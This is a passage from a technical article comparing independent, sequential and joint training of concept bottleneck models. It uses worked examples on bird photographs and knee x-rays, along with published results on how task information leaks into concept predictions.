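For example, the grade might be the sum of narrowing and bone spurs. If an x-ray is equally consistent with narrowing of 1 or 2 and clearly shows spurs of 1, the concept prediction is (1.5, 1). The head returns 2.5, the average of the two possible grades. Koh and colleagues' analysis assumes this kind of linear relationship, so it leaves out the main drawback of independent training.

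With a non-linear head, the second equality fails because the average of *f*(*c*) generally differs from *f* of the average. Suppose a head returns 1 for narrowing of 2 or more and 0 otherwise. At a predicted narrowing of 1.5, it returns 0, although the label is 1 in half of these cases. Even the single-layer head for birds is non-linear, since a softmax turns its scores into species probabilities.

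Biased predictions also cause errors. If the concept predictor outputs 1.4 for knees whose true narrowing averages 1, even a linear head passes the error on to the grade. For yes-or-no concepts, developers can reduce this problem without changing the head by calibrating the probabilities, so that a concept with a predicted probability of 0.7 is present about 70% of the time. Ragkousis and Parbhoo do this by fitting a logistic curve to the scores. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit a more flexible curve that never decreases.

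### A worked example with two concepts

Suppose a model predicts whether a bird is two-toned. The concepts are "black wings" (*c*₁) and "black tail" (*c*₂), and the label is 1 when exactly one of them holds. Most photographs are clear, and the concept predictor gets both concepts right. In the rest, the bird is a silhouette. Every silhouetted bird is either black all over or pale all over, with equal probability, so its true label is always 0.

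For a silhouette, the best prediction for each concept is 0.5. An independently trained head can learn

$$f(c_1,c_2)=c_1+c_2-2c_1c_2$$

which is correct for all four combinations of true concepts. At (0.5, 0.5) it returns 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The concepts are complete and their predicted probabilities are correct, yet the model rates a silhouette as equally likely to be two-toned or not.

The error comes from the product *c*₁*c*₂. Its true average over silhouettes is 0.5, because both concepts are true together in half of them, but multiplying the two predictions gives 0.25. If wing and tail color varied independently in silhouettes, 0.25 would be correct, and so would the head's output of 0.5.

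A head trained on predicted concepts receives (0.5, 0.5) with the label 0 and learns to return 0. Several functions fit all its training data, including the absolute difference $\lvert c_1-c_2\rvert$ and the squared difference $(c_1-c_2)^2$. The table shows what happens when someone corrects the concepts of a silhouetted bird that is black all over.

| Concepts corrected | Input to the head | Independent head | Head fitted to predictions: absolute difference | Head fitted to predictions: squared difference |
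|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wings | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wings and tail | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer is 0 in every row. Without corrections, only the heads fitted to predictions are right. Correcting the wings value makes those heads' answers worse, because their training data never included (1, 0.5) and so doesn't determine what they should return for it. The same correction neither improves nor worsens the independent head's answer.

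With both concepts corrected, all three heads predict the correct label. The independent head does so because its training inputs included (1, 1). The other two do so only because the training set also included clear photographs. If every training photograph had been a silhouette, a head that always returned 0 would have fitted the training data perfectly but would miss every two-toned bird, even with both concepts corrected.

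True concepts alone do not determine what the head returns for values between 0 and 1, so the formula for the independent head is only one possibility. The absolute difference also matches all four combinations of true concepts, and independent training could have produced it and got silhouettes right by luck.

### What hard concepts add and what they cost

A hard model removes this uncertainty by passing only 0s and 1s to the head. The head was trained on both values, but it may not have been trained on the combination it receives. For example, a model that thresholds each concept separately can predict both fur and scales for the same animal.

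Havasi and colleagues recommend hard concepts mainly to prevent leakage. They attribute leakage to soft models trained sequentially or jointly, where the head can learn what small differences in probability mean. An independently trained head cannot learn this because it is trained on true concepts, even if it receives probabilities at test time. With independent training, the main benefit of hard concepts is that the head no longer receives intermediate values.

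The drawback of thresholding is that it discards the predictor's confidence. For a silhouette, predictions of 0.51 and 0.52 both become 1, and the head classifies the bird correctly. If noise lowers the second prediction to 0.49, it becomes 0, and the head wrongly classifies the bird as two-toned.

Havasi and colleagues' averaging method, which they approximate with 200 random draws, avoids this instability. But if the predictor treats the two concepts as independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Two of the four are two-toned, so the average is again 0.5.

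The amount of information that thresholding removes depends on the annotations. Saralajew and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the concept scores of jointly trained CUB models, before and after converting the scores to 0 or 1. The conversion lowered species accuracy by 5.1 points for models trained on per-image annotations, but by only 0.6 points for models trained on species-level labels. In the species-level case, the classifier still identified 68.5% of the birds from these hard concepts alone. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also cites earlier evidence that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones.

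### The gap between hard and soft models

Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models in 2022 on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. For the hospital task, they defined 22 yes-or-no concepts, such as "severe hypotension", and predicted an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. In the table, concept accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets every concept right, so it is much lower than the usual accuracy averaged over concepts.

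| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: task accuracy | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard, independent | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, independent, with dependent concepts | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

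On the hospital task, the hard and soft independent models had the same concept accuracy and the same kind of head, so averaging over 0s and 1s instead of passing on probabilities seems to add about 0.7 points. The 6.7-point difference on birds is harder to interpret because the hard model also had a two-layer head instead of a single layer and trained for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 60. Its concept predictor was also far more accurate, although both predictors had the same objective.

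The ordinary hard model is 1.4 points less accurate than the soft joint model on the hospital task and 3.2 points less accurate on birds. Havasi and colleagues say such gaps can arise because the concept set is insufficient or because the concept predictor cannot express dependence between concepts. Both concept sets in this experiment were complete by their measure, so they attribute these gaps to the predictor's limitation.

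**Dependence between concepts.** Their remedy is an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one at a time and uses the values it has already drawn:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p\big(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}\big)$$

For a silhouette, it would pick black or pale wings with equal probability and then always give the tail the same color. The only possible combinations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the independent head returns 0 for both. The head was not the problem in this example and needs no retraining.

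This predictor raised the hard model's accuracy by 1.9 points on the hospital task and 2.2 on CUB. That put it slightly above the soft joint model on the hospital task and one point below it on CUB. The predictor also made each training epoch about six times as long on the hospital task and 1.6 times as long on CUB. CUB is a favorable case because its species-level labels allow at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts.

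When the concept set is insufficient for predicting the label, a better concept predictor does not help. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example with three mutually exclusive concepts. A head trained on the true concepts has only three possible inputs, and it reached 74.5% accuracy. A head trained on predicted concepts reached 95.9%, because the predictions contained more information about the input than the concept labels did.

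For such cases, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed 0/1 concepts that the model learns from the task loss. They withheld some annotated concepts to create a gap between hard and soft models, and the side channel closed it. The head still learns from the true values of the named concepts, but it has to train jointly with the unnamed ones, so training is no longer fully independent.

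They also propose a completeness score to show when a side channel is needed:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

This score is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. If a hard model performs poorly despite a score near 1, the concept predictor is the part to improve.

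CUB counts as complete here only because of its species-level labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of head on the true per-image annotations, the best reached 37.5% accuracy, while a jointly trained model with the same annotations reached 58.2%.

### Later work on dependent concepts

More recent results are less favorable to the autoregressive model. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) compared it with an ordinary hard model and with the paper's own stochastic model. The stochastic model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits, including how they vary together, and draws 0/1 concepts from it. Correcting one concept therefore also changes the probabilities of related concepts. In the silhouette example, learning that the wings are black would make a black tail more likely.

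| Hard model | Training of the head | CUB accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Joint | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| Autoregressive | Independent | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Stochastic | Joint | 69.9% | 71.7% |

The autoregressive model was the least accurate of the three on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, for which language and vision models supplied the concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to its independently trained head and suspect the concepts are insufficient for the task. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the head, because the concept predictors also differ. The autoregressive model also took 15 times as long as the others to make predictions. The stochastic design works with all three training regimes, so a developer can model dependencies between concepts and train the head independently without that delay.

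Research on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, has reached similar conclusions about dependence between concepts. These systems often learn concepts from labels and rules instead of concept annotations. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that common training losses push predictors that treat concepts as independent toward overconfidence, so they cannot represent several valid possibilities at once. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) demonstrates the problem with handwritten digits and the same "exactly one of two" rule. If the model gives each concept a probability of 0.5, it also gives each label 0.5, so it cannot be unsure of the digits but sure of the label. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a predictor that can represent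 dependence between concepts.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that these limits apply only to models designed to impose independence between concepts. Independent training does not require that design. It is called independent because the two parts of the model are fitted separately.

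## Sequential training of the label head on predicted concepts

Sequential training keeps the concept predictor of independent training but fits the head to predicted concepts, which are what it will receive in use.

### Fitting the head to a frozen predictor

For the knee model, the procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the concept predictor *g* to x-rays with annotated findings.
2. Freeze *g*, so that its parameters no longer change.
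3. Run *g* once over x-rays that have grades, and store the ten predicted findings for each.
4. Fit the head *f* to the stored predictions and the grades.

Steps 3 and 4 need grades but no annotated findings. A hospital with 5,000 fully annotated x-rays and another 50,000 that have only a grade could therefore use all 55,000 to fit the head. Independent training needs concept labels for both parts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, describes this requirement as a frequent limitation in practice. The drawback of sequential training is that the head depends on one particular predictor, so anyone who retrains *g* should repeat steps 3 and 4.

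### What the head learns from the predictor's errors

With unlimited data, step 4 finds the best head of its type for the given predictor. Its expected loss on new images can't exceed that of an independently trained head of the same type:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f_{\text{seq}}(\hat g(x)),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f_{\text{ind}}(\hat g(x)),y)\big]$$

This holds because sequential training minimizes the left side over all such heads, including the independent one.

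An invented example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the grade equals the narrowing on the inner side of the knee, *c*₁, and does not depend on the narrowing on the outer side, *c*₂. Some x-rays are slightly tilted, which adds the same error *e* to both predictions, so the predictor outputs *c*₁ + *e* and *c*₂ + *e*. All values are deviations from their averages, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *e* are independent, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25.

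| Linear head | Predicted grade | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true concepts | *ĉ*₁ | 0.25 |
| Fitted to the inner prediction only | 0.80 *ĉ*₁ | 0.20 |
| Fitted to both predictions | 0.89 *ĉ*₁ − 0.44 *ĉ*₂ | 0.11 |

The weight of 0.80 reduces the influence of an unreliable prediction. The head fitted to both predictions does better because their errors are correlated. A high outer value suggests that the x-ray was tilted, so the head subtracts part of that value. A radiologist could misread the negative weight as meaning that narrowing on the outer side makes arthritis milder.

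If a predictor output the average true finding for each x-ray, it would already have made these corrections, and a linear head would have nothing left to gain. Real predictors don't do this perfectly, so a linear head can still gain. A non-linear head can gain even when the probabilities are well calibrated, as in the example of the silhouetted birds. Havasi and colleagues add that a head trained on probabilities can learn that two concepts, such as fur and scales, don't occur together, even if the predictor gives both a positive probability.

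The measured gains from sequential training vary widely. In the 2020 experiments, it had a slightly lower error than independent training on the knee task and about the same error on the bird task. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found larger differences in 2024 with two other heads, a decision tree and Entropy-Net, a neural network that produces logical rules. In their handwritten digit task, the concepts are properties such as thickness and length, each recorded as small, medium or large. Their bird task uses 45 of the 112 CUB concepts. In their hospital task, the model predicts whether intensive-care patients will recover or die, using 18 concepts derived from organ-failure scores.

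| Task accuracy | Digits | Birds, 45 concepts | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, independent | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
| Tree, sequential | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Entropy-Net, independent | 45.10% | 53.74% | 82.55% |
| Entropy-Net, sequential | 52.26% | 65.23% | 83.34% |
| Unconstrained model | 99.99% | 84.35% | 92.74% |

Within each dataset, all four bottleneck models have the same concept accuracy. Sequential training is more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 11.5 points. But the concept sets are incomplete, so some of the gain may come from leakage rather than from correcting the predictor's errors.

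The head also depends on how well the concept predictor estimates its uncertainty. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compared two concept losses in sequential training, the usual cross-entropy and a new loss based on preference optimization. The new loss raised task accuracy from 73.0% to 74.1% on CUB, from 89.8% to 90.6% on the animal photographs of AWA2, and from 29.7% to 32.5% on the faces of CelebA. The area under the ROC curve for the concepts rose by at most 0.003. That measure depends only on how the predictor ranks images, so two predictors can score the same and still differ in their confidence. The paper hypothesizes that better uncertainty estimates explain the gain in task accuracy. When choosing between concept predictors for sequential training, fitting a head to each and comparing task accuracy is safer than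 relying on the area under the ROC curve.

### Overfitted predictions on the training images

Sequential training avoids a train-test mismatch only if the concept predictions for the training images resemble those for new images. Zhang and colleagues write that there is no mismatch because the head learns from predicted concepts, but in Koh and colleagues' objective, *g* and the head learn from the same examples. If *g* has overfitted, its predictions for those examples are more accurate than its predictions for new images, and the head learns to rely too heavily on predicted concepts. In the extreme case, *g* reproduces every training annotation exactly, and sequential training is identical to independent training.

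In the tilted x-ray example, suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.01 on the training images but still 0.25 on new ones. The head then learns 0.99 *ĉ*₁ − 0.04 *ĉ*₂, and its error on new x-rays is 0.23. This is only slightly better than the independent head's 0.25, although an error of 0.11 was possible.

This may partly explain why sequential and independent training gave such similar results on birds in 2020. After choosing their settings, Koh and colleagues retrained the bird models on the training and validation images together until convergence, which gives a large network plenty of time to memorize annotations. They did not test this explanation.

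The gap between the predictor's concept accuracy on its training images and on held-out images shows how serious the problem is. If the gap is small, the stored predictions are realistic enough. If it is large, the simplest remedy is to reserve some images for fitting the head, but this leaves less data for the concept predictor.

Out-of-fold predictions avoid that loss:

1. Divide the training images into five parts, called folds. For the knee data, keep all x-rays of a patient in the same fold, since images of one knee from successive years are very similar.
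2. Fit five concept predictors, each on four of the folds, and use each one to predict the concepts in the fold it did not train on.
3. Pool these predictions and fit the head to them.
4. Fit a final concept predictor to all the images, and use it with this head.

Every prediction in step 3 comes from a network that never trained on that image. The procedure requires six training runs of *g* instead of one. It also leaves a small mismatch in the other direction, because each of the five networks trained on only 80% of the data and probably makes slightly more errors than the final one.

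No published study seems to have tested whether out-of-fold predictions improve concept bottleneck models. The closest evidence comes from causal inference, where researchers use the same idea, called cross-fitting, to estimate treatment effects. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) describes cross-fitting as a way to control the bias that arises when a model makes predictions for its own training examples, and cites theoretical support and benefits in simulations.

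*Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports mixed results for two-fold cross-fitting. The method learns a low-dimensional summary of a high-dimensional variable from one half of the data, estimates a causal effect from the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In one setting, the results were close to those obtained with the true summary at every sample size. In the other, with 5,000 samples or fewer, cross-fitting did worse than using no summary, because half of the data was sometimes too little to learn the summary. Five folds should reduce that problem, since each predictor trains on 80% of the data instead of 50%.

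Neither paper measures how accurately a head predicts labels, so the case for out-of-fold predictions in concept bottleneck models rests on the argument about overfitting. A developer should check on held-out data whether these predictions improve label accuracy.

### How a frozen predictor still leaks

Freezing *g* prevents the task loss from changing the concepts, but it does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the three-concept experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* mentioned earlier. Their artificial dataset had two input features and 300 examples of each concept. About 60% of the examples had a positive label, and the boundary between positive and negative labels cut across the concepts. They trained four small networks of similar design.

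1. A head trained on the true concepts reached 74.5% task accuracy. It learned to predict a positive label for two of them and a negative label for the third.
2. A concept predictor trained on the two features, without the labels, picked the right concept 87.0% of the time.
3. A head trained on the frozen predictor's three outputs reached 95.9%.
4. A network trained to predict the label directly from the features reached 99.3%.

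Task accuracy was thus 21.4 points higher with an imperfect concept predictor than with the true concepts. The 95.9% comes from a predictor with unbounded outputs. Applying a sigmoid to keep the outputs between 0 and 1 lowered task accuracy to 89.5%, still 15 points above the result with true concepts.

The extra accuracy comes from information about the input that the concept scores retain. Suppose annotators call a beak "long" if it exceeds about 5 cm, but two species differ in whether their beaks exceed 8 cm. The true concept is 1 for both a 6 cm and a 9 cm beak, so it can't separate the species. Because annotators disagree about borderline beaks, the predictor might learn the probability σ(length − 5), which is 0.73 at 6 cm and 0.98 at 9 cm. A head with a cutoff of 0.95 then separates the species almost perfectly, even though the predictor was trained without species labels.

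More generally, the last layer of a concept predictor usually computes each logit as a linear function of the image's features *z*:

$$\ell_j=w_j^{\top}z+b_j=\lVert w_j\rVert\,d_j$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the signed distance from the image to the boundary of concept *j*, the surface where the predicted probability is 0.5. The true concept shows, at best, which side of the boundary the image is on. The logit also gives the distance, and several logits together work like coordinates. In the experiment, the three outputs lay on a plane because the concepts are mutually exclusive, and that plane was a slightly distorted copy of the original two-feature space. The head could therefore learn nearly the same label boundary as the direct network. The sigmoid compresses large distances into values near 0 or 1, which distorts the copy more and makes the boundary harder to learn.

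Predicted concepts can help the head predict a label even when the true concepts are unrelated to it. In a second experiment, the researchers removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a predictor for the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Both true concepts were 0 for every image, so they could not help predict whether a digit was odd or even. A head trained on the two predicted probabilities still got 69% right, compared with an expected 50% from guessing.

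They also invented meaningless concepts by cutting the space of pixel values at random and recording which side each image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, the label head reached 92.4% accuracy on the odd-or-even task using predicted probabilities, and 78.3% using 0/1 values. So even 0/1 concepts carry a lot of information when there are enough of them.

High task accuracy after sequential training therefore does not prove that the concepts matter for the label. Accuracy above the maximum achievable from the true concepts, such as 95.9% against 74.5%, is a sign of leakage.

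### Sub-trees where the true concepts run out

Ragkousis and Parbhoo accept some leakage but confine it to the cases that true concepts cannot resolve. Their head is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts and sorts the examples into groups called leaves. They build it in stages:

1. Train the concept predictor and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Fit a main tree to the true concepts, with a minimum number of training examples per leaf.
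3. For each leaf, take the training examples that reach it. Replace the concepts used on the way to that leaf with predicted probabilities, and keep the true values of all other concepts.
4. Fit a new tree to these examples with the same minimum leaf size. If it finds a useful split, attach it to the leaf as a sub-tree.

All the examples in a leaf have the same true values for the concepts on the path to it. If the sub-tree can split them further by one of those concepts, it must be using extra information in the predicted probabilities. Keeping the minimum leaf size the same ensures that the sub-tree does not gain merely from being allowed smaller leaves.

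In one leaf of the bird model, the main tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The sub-tree split them by whether the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%, as it tended to be for the red-bellied species. A user can see that this split depends on the predictor's confidence and may choose to rely on the main tree alone.

Adding the sub-trees to the main tree raised task accuracy from 47.20% to 49.62% on digits, from 46.51% to 47.39% on birds and from 81.65% to 82.05% on intensive-care records. The combined model was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary sequential tree on digits, but 8.2 points less accurate on birds and one point less accurate on intensive-care records. An ordinary sequential tree can use probabilities from its first question, while the combined model can use them only after the main tree has finished.

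In a smaller model for the digits 6, 8 and 9, this design confined leakage to three of the 15 leaves, the only ones that gained a sub-tree. Accuracy in those leaves rose from 44.8% to 45.8%, from 37.4% to 41.7% and from 44.9% to 57.7%.

The design still leaves some mismatch between training and use. Training examples are assigned to leaves using their true concepts, while new images are assigned using predicted ones. The sub-trees are also trained on predictions for the concept predictor's own training images, so overfitting in the predictor would harm them too.

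### Sequential training on pretrained backbones

Sequential training is the most common regime for models that get their concepts from pretrained vision-language models. The survey by Knab and colleagues lists the training regime of each model it covers. Of the 35 entries that process images with the vision-language model CLIP or a close relative, 25 use sequential training only, compared with seven of the 34 entries that use only a convolutional network.

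The survey's classifications of individual models can be wrong. It lists Label-Free CBM, an influential 2023 model, as jointly trained, but Tapli and colleagues, who describe the model's two stages in detail, say they are trained one after the other, which would make it sequential.

Sequential training is practical with a frozen backbone. The backbone has to process each image only once, and a developer can store the resulting features and use them to train the concept predictor and then the head. In many of these models, each concept score is the similarity between the image's features and those of a text such as "long beak", so only the head needs training. Joint training would offer less than usual, because the task loss could adjust only the small layer that computes the concepts. Independent training would need true concept labels, which these models are designed to avoid.

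Overfitting is also less of a problem here. Similarity scores from a frozen model have not been fitted to the training images, so unless the model's original training data included those images, the scores should look much the same on new ones. If the developer trains a concept layer, out-of-fold predictions take little compute, because only that small layer has to be fitted several times.

But leakage can be severe. These models often use hundreds or thousands of concepts, and the head can reconstruct the image's features from that many linear scores, whatever the concepts mean, as it did when Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters as concepts.

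## Joint training of both parts on a weighted loss

Sequential training fits the concept predictor to the concept annotations alone. Joint training also uses the task labels to train it, which can make its predictions more useful to the head but less faithful to the concepts.

### One training step

For the knee model, each update has four steps.

1. Run a batch of x-rays through the concept predictor *g* to get ten predicted findings for each.
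2. Run those findings through the head *f* to get predicted grades.
3. Compute the task loss on the grades and the concept loss on the findings, and multiply the concept loss by λ.
4. Send the gradient of the sum back through the whole network and update both parts.

The head's parameters affect only the task loss, so the head trains much as it does in sequential training, except that its inputs keep changing. The concept predictor's parameters affect both losses, so they receive a gradient from each. An x-ray without annotated findings has no concept loss, so only the task gradient would act on its predicted findings.

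Training on a weighted sum of the concept and task losses is joint only if the task gradient passes back through the predicted concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) minimizes such a sum, with a weight of 1 on the concept loss and 0.1 on the task loss, but gives the head true concepts during training to limit leakage. This blocks that gradient, so the head is in effect trained independently.

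Training both parts at the same time does not by itself make the training joint. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains them together, but the concept layer has a separate optimizer that does not use the task loss. The paper calls its method sequential, which is reasonable as long as the layers below the concept layer are frozen. It also uses "independent" for earlier models that first learned the concept layer and then a classifier, which others call sequential training. Since papers use these names differently, a more reliable test is whether the task loss can change the concept predictions.

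### Where a concept prediction settles

Take one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no label. The concept has logit ℓ, predicted probability *p* = σ(ℓ) and true value *c*. A linear head multiplies the logit by a weight *w*, adds the contributions of the other concepts and a constant, and applies a sigmoid to get the label probability *q*. The true label is *y*. With cross-entropy for both losses, the two gradients that reach the logit are

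$$\frac{\partial(\lambda L_C)}{\partial \ell}=\lambda\,(p-c),\qquad \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \ell}=w\,(q-y)$$

Training lowers the logit when their sum is positive and raises it when the sum is negative. The logit stops moving when the sum is zero:

$$\lambda\,(p-c)=w\,(y-q)$$

The right side measures the influence of the task loss. It is large when the head gives the concept a large weight and the label prediction is still poor.

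Suppose the label is 1, the model predicts it at 0.7, the head's weight is 2 and the true concept is 0. The label loss pulls the concept prediction upward with strength 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. If the label prediction stays at 0.7, the predicted concept probability *p* settles where λ*p* = 0.6. With λ = 10, *p* is 0.06, close to the true value. With λ = 1, *p* is 0.6, on the wrong side of 0.5. If λ is below 0.6, there is no balance point because *p* cannot exceed 1.

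These figures exaggerate the effect of a small λ, because raising the logit also improves the label prediction, so the label loss pushes the logit up less. In the next table, both predictions can change. The other concepts and the constant add a fixed 6.35 to the label score, the amount that gives a label prediction of 0.7 when λ is 10.

| λ | Concept prediction (true value 0) | Label prediction (true value 1) | Concept loss |
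|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.998 | 0.62 |

The concept loss grows tenfold from the first row to the last, but the concept prediction rounds to 0 in every row, so concept accuracy would stay at 100%.

The task loss can also help the model predict the concept. If the true concept in this example were 1, both gradients would raise the logit. This fits joint training's slightly lower concept error on the bird dataset.

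With more than two labels, the pull is the sum of *w*(*y* − *q*) over all of them, each with its own weight. In their bird models, Koh and colleagues weighted each concept's loss by its class imbalance, about nine to one on average, so that rare "present" labels would count for more. A given pull therefore moves a concept's prediction further from its true value when the concept is absent than when it is present.

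A real network cannot adjust each logit separately, because all the images share its parameters, so the two gradients balance only on average over the training set. If the head has a constant term, training also brings the average of *y* − *q* to zero. If the concept layer also has a constant term and its loss is unweighted, the average of *p* − *c* must then be zero too. A fully trained joint model can therefore rate "black wings" too high for some species and too low for others while its average prediction equals the frequency the annotators recorded, so comparing those two averages will not reveal the distortion.

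### Label information that concept accuracy does not detect

Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls. Suppose two bird species both lack black wings. A joint model could predict black wings at 0.05 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Both predictions count as correct, but their logits are −2.9 and −0.8. A head with a weight of 5 on this concept turns that difference into more than ten points of label score, enough to separate the species almost perfectly.

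The difference can be much smaller if the head's weight is larger. If *p* is the best estimate of a concept, shifting its logit by a small amount δ raises the expected concept loss by only about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^{2}$$

while the label score changes by *w*δ. Halving the shift and doubling the weight leaves the label score unchanged and cuts the cost in concept loss to a quarter. Predictions of 0.05 and 0.06 could separate the two species nearly as well, with a weight of 50. In practice, penalties on large weights and the predictor's own imprecision limit how far this can go.

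The clothing dataset of Kalampalikis and colleagues shows a very large effect on real images. Several garments share the same concept values, so a head given the eight true concepts classifies only 60% of the garments correctly. A jointly trained model that passes probabilities to its head reached 91.2%, only 1.5 points below the unconstrained model, with a concept accuracy of 96.7%. Two models with hard concepts stayed below the 60% limit, although their concept accuracy was about two points higher, at about 98.9%. The joint model therefore scored 31 points more than its concepts could support, which its concept accuracy alone would not reveal.

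The same researchers found that a jointly trained model needs concepts in which to encode the extra information. They built a joint model in which the designer decides which concepts each label may depend on. For example, the score for "T-shirt" may use the concept "tops" but not the concepts for shoes or bags. Compared with a model in which every label could use every concept, these restrictions lowered task accuracy from 90.3% to 57.3% and raised concept accuracy from 96.4% to 99.1%. The unrestricted model had presumably been using small variations in irrelevant concepts to tell one kind of top from another.

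Making mutually exclusive concepts share one total probability also helped, though less reliably. With an unrestricted head, it lowered task accuracy to 67.6%, with a standard deviation of nearly eight points across runs. Restricting the head is practical for anyone who wants joint training and knows which concepts matter for which labels, but it gives up the extra accuracy when the concept set is incomplete.

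*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed that a frozen predictor also leaks, so we need a comparison with sequential training to see what the task gradient adds. Ragkousis and Parbhoo make this comparison with their decision trees for the digits 6, 8 and 9. Their main tree uses true concepts, and a leaf gets a sub-tree only if the predicted probabilities allow a further split. With a predictor trained on concepts alone, three of the 15 leaves got a sub-tree. With a jointly trained predictor, six did, and the gains were much larger.

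| Leaf | Main tree only | With sub-tree, concept-trained predictor | With sub-tree, jointly trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52.6% | No useful split | 90.7% |
| 10 | 58.3% | No useful split | 91.5% |
| 13 | 39.2% | No useful split | 82.0% |
| 14 | 44.9% | 57.7% | 80.7% |

In leaf 14, the first split on a probability gave 0.23 bits of information about the digit with the concept-trained predictor and 0.97 bits with the joint one. The images and true concepts were the same, so the task gradient likely caused the difference. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate the probabilities of their sequential models but not those of their joint models, because the joint models' probabilities no longer measure the predictor's confidence in the concept. A joint model's output of "length: large, 70%" therefore can't be read as a 70% chance that the digit is long.

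### Training with a single concept

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck in a joint model restricts the information used to predict the grade. They trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten findings, and repeated this for each finding. A single finding provides fairly little information about the grade, so a model that predicts the grade from it alone should have a high error.

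For each finding, they trained a joint, a sequential and an independent model, and compared all three with the independent model's head when it received the true finding at test time. The joint models used λ = 1, the value that Koh and colleagues had chosen for ten findings. The table gives the root mean square errors in the predicted grade, averaged over five random initializations, with standard deviations below 0.01.

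| Model | Lowest of the ten | Mean of the ten | Highest of the ten | All ten findings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head given true findings | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error with any single finding was at most 0.08 higher than with all ten. Its lowest single-finding error, 0.44, came with one of the two least informative findings, even though the head had an error of 0.80 when given that finding's true values. The one number in the bottleneck must therefore have carried a lot of information about the grade besides the finding.

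An idealized case shows how one number can do both jobs. Suppose that a finding and the grade both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that the network can read both perfectly from the x-ray. With squared-error losses, a linear head and λ = 1, the joint loss is lowest when the bottleneck outputs the average of the two,

$$\hat c=\frac{c+y}{2}$$

and the head passes this on as the predicted grade. The error in the grade is then 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the best linear head on the true finding. But the output still has a correlation of 0.87 with the true finding, so it would look like a decent prediction of it.

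Margeloiu and colleagues did not report concept errors for these models, so their experiment shows that the joint bottleneck encoded the grade but not whether it still predicted the finding. A radiologist would be misled by an output that mixes the finding with the grade, and could not use one that no longer reflects the finding at all.

Comparing the joint model with the head given true findings also slightly overstates the effect of the task gradient. The independent models had a lower error than that head for six of the ten findings, even though their predictors never learned from grades, possibly because a finding is recorded as a coarse score, while a prediction can fall between two scores and so express a borderline case. Comparing joint with sequential training measures the effect better, because both heads learn from predicted findings. Joint training has a lower error for every finding,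 by 0.07 to 0.31, which is still a large effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a joint model with all ten findings. With nine findings removed and λ still at 1, only one concept loss opposes the task loss, and the whole task gradient acts on a single output. With ten findings, that gradient is spread over ten outputs, and the findings together nearly determine the grade, so the model has less to gain from leakage. The full model's error of 0.42 is also far above the 0.16 achievable with the true findings. Its task accuracy therefore shows no sign of leakage, but does not rule it out.

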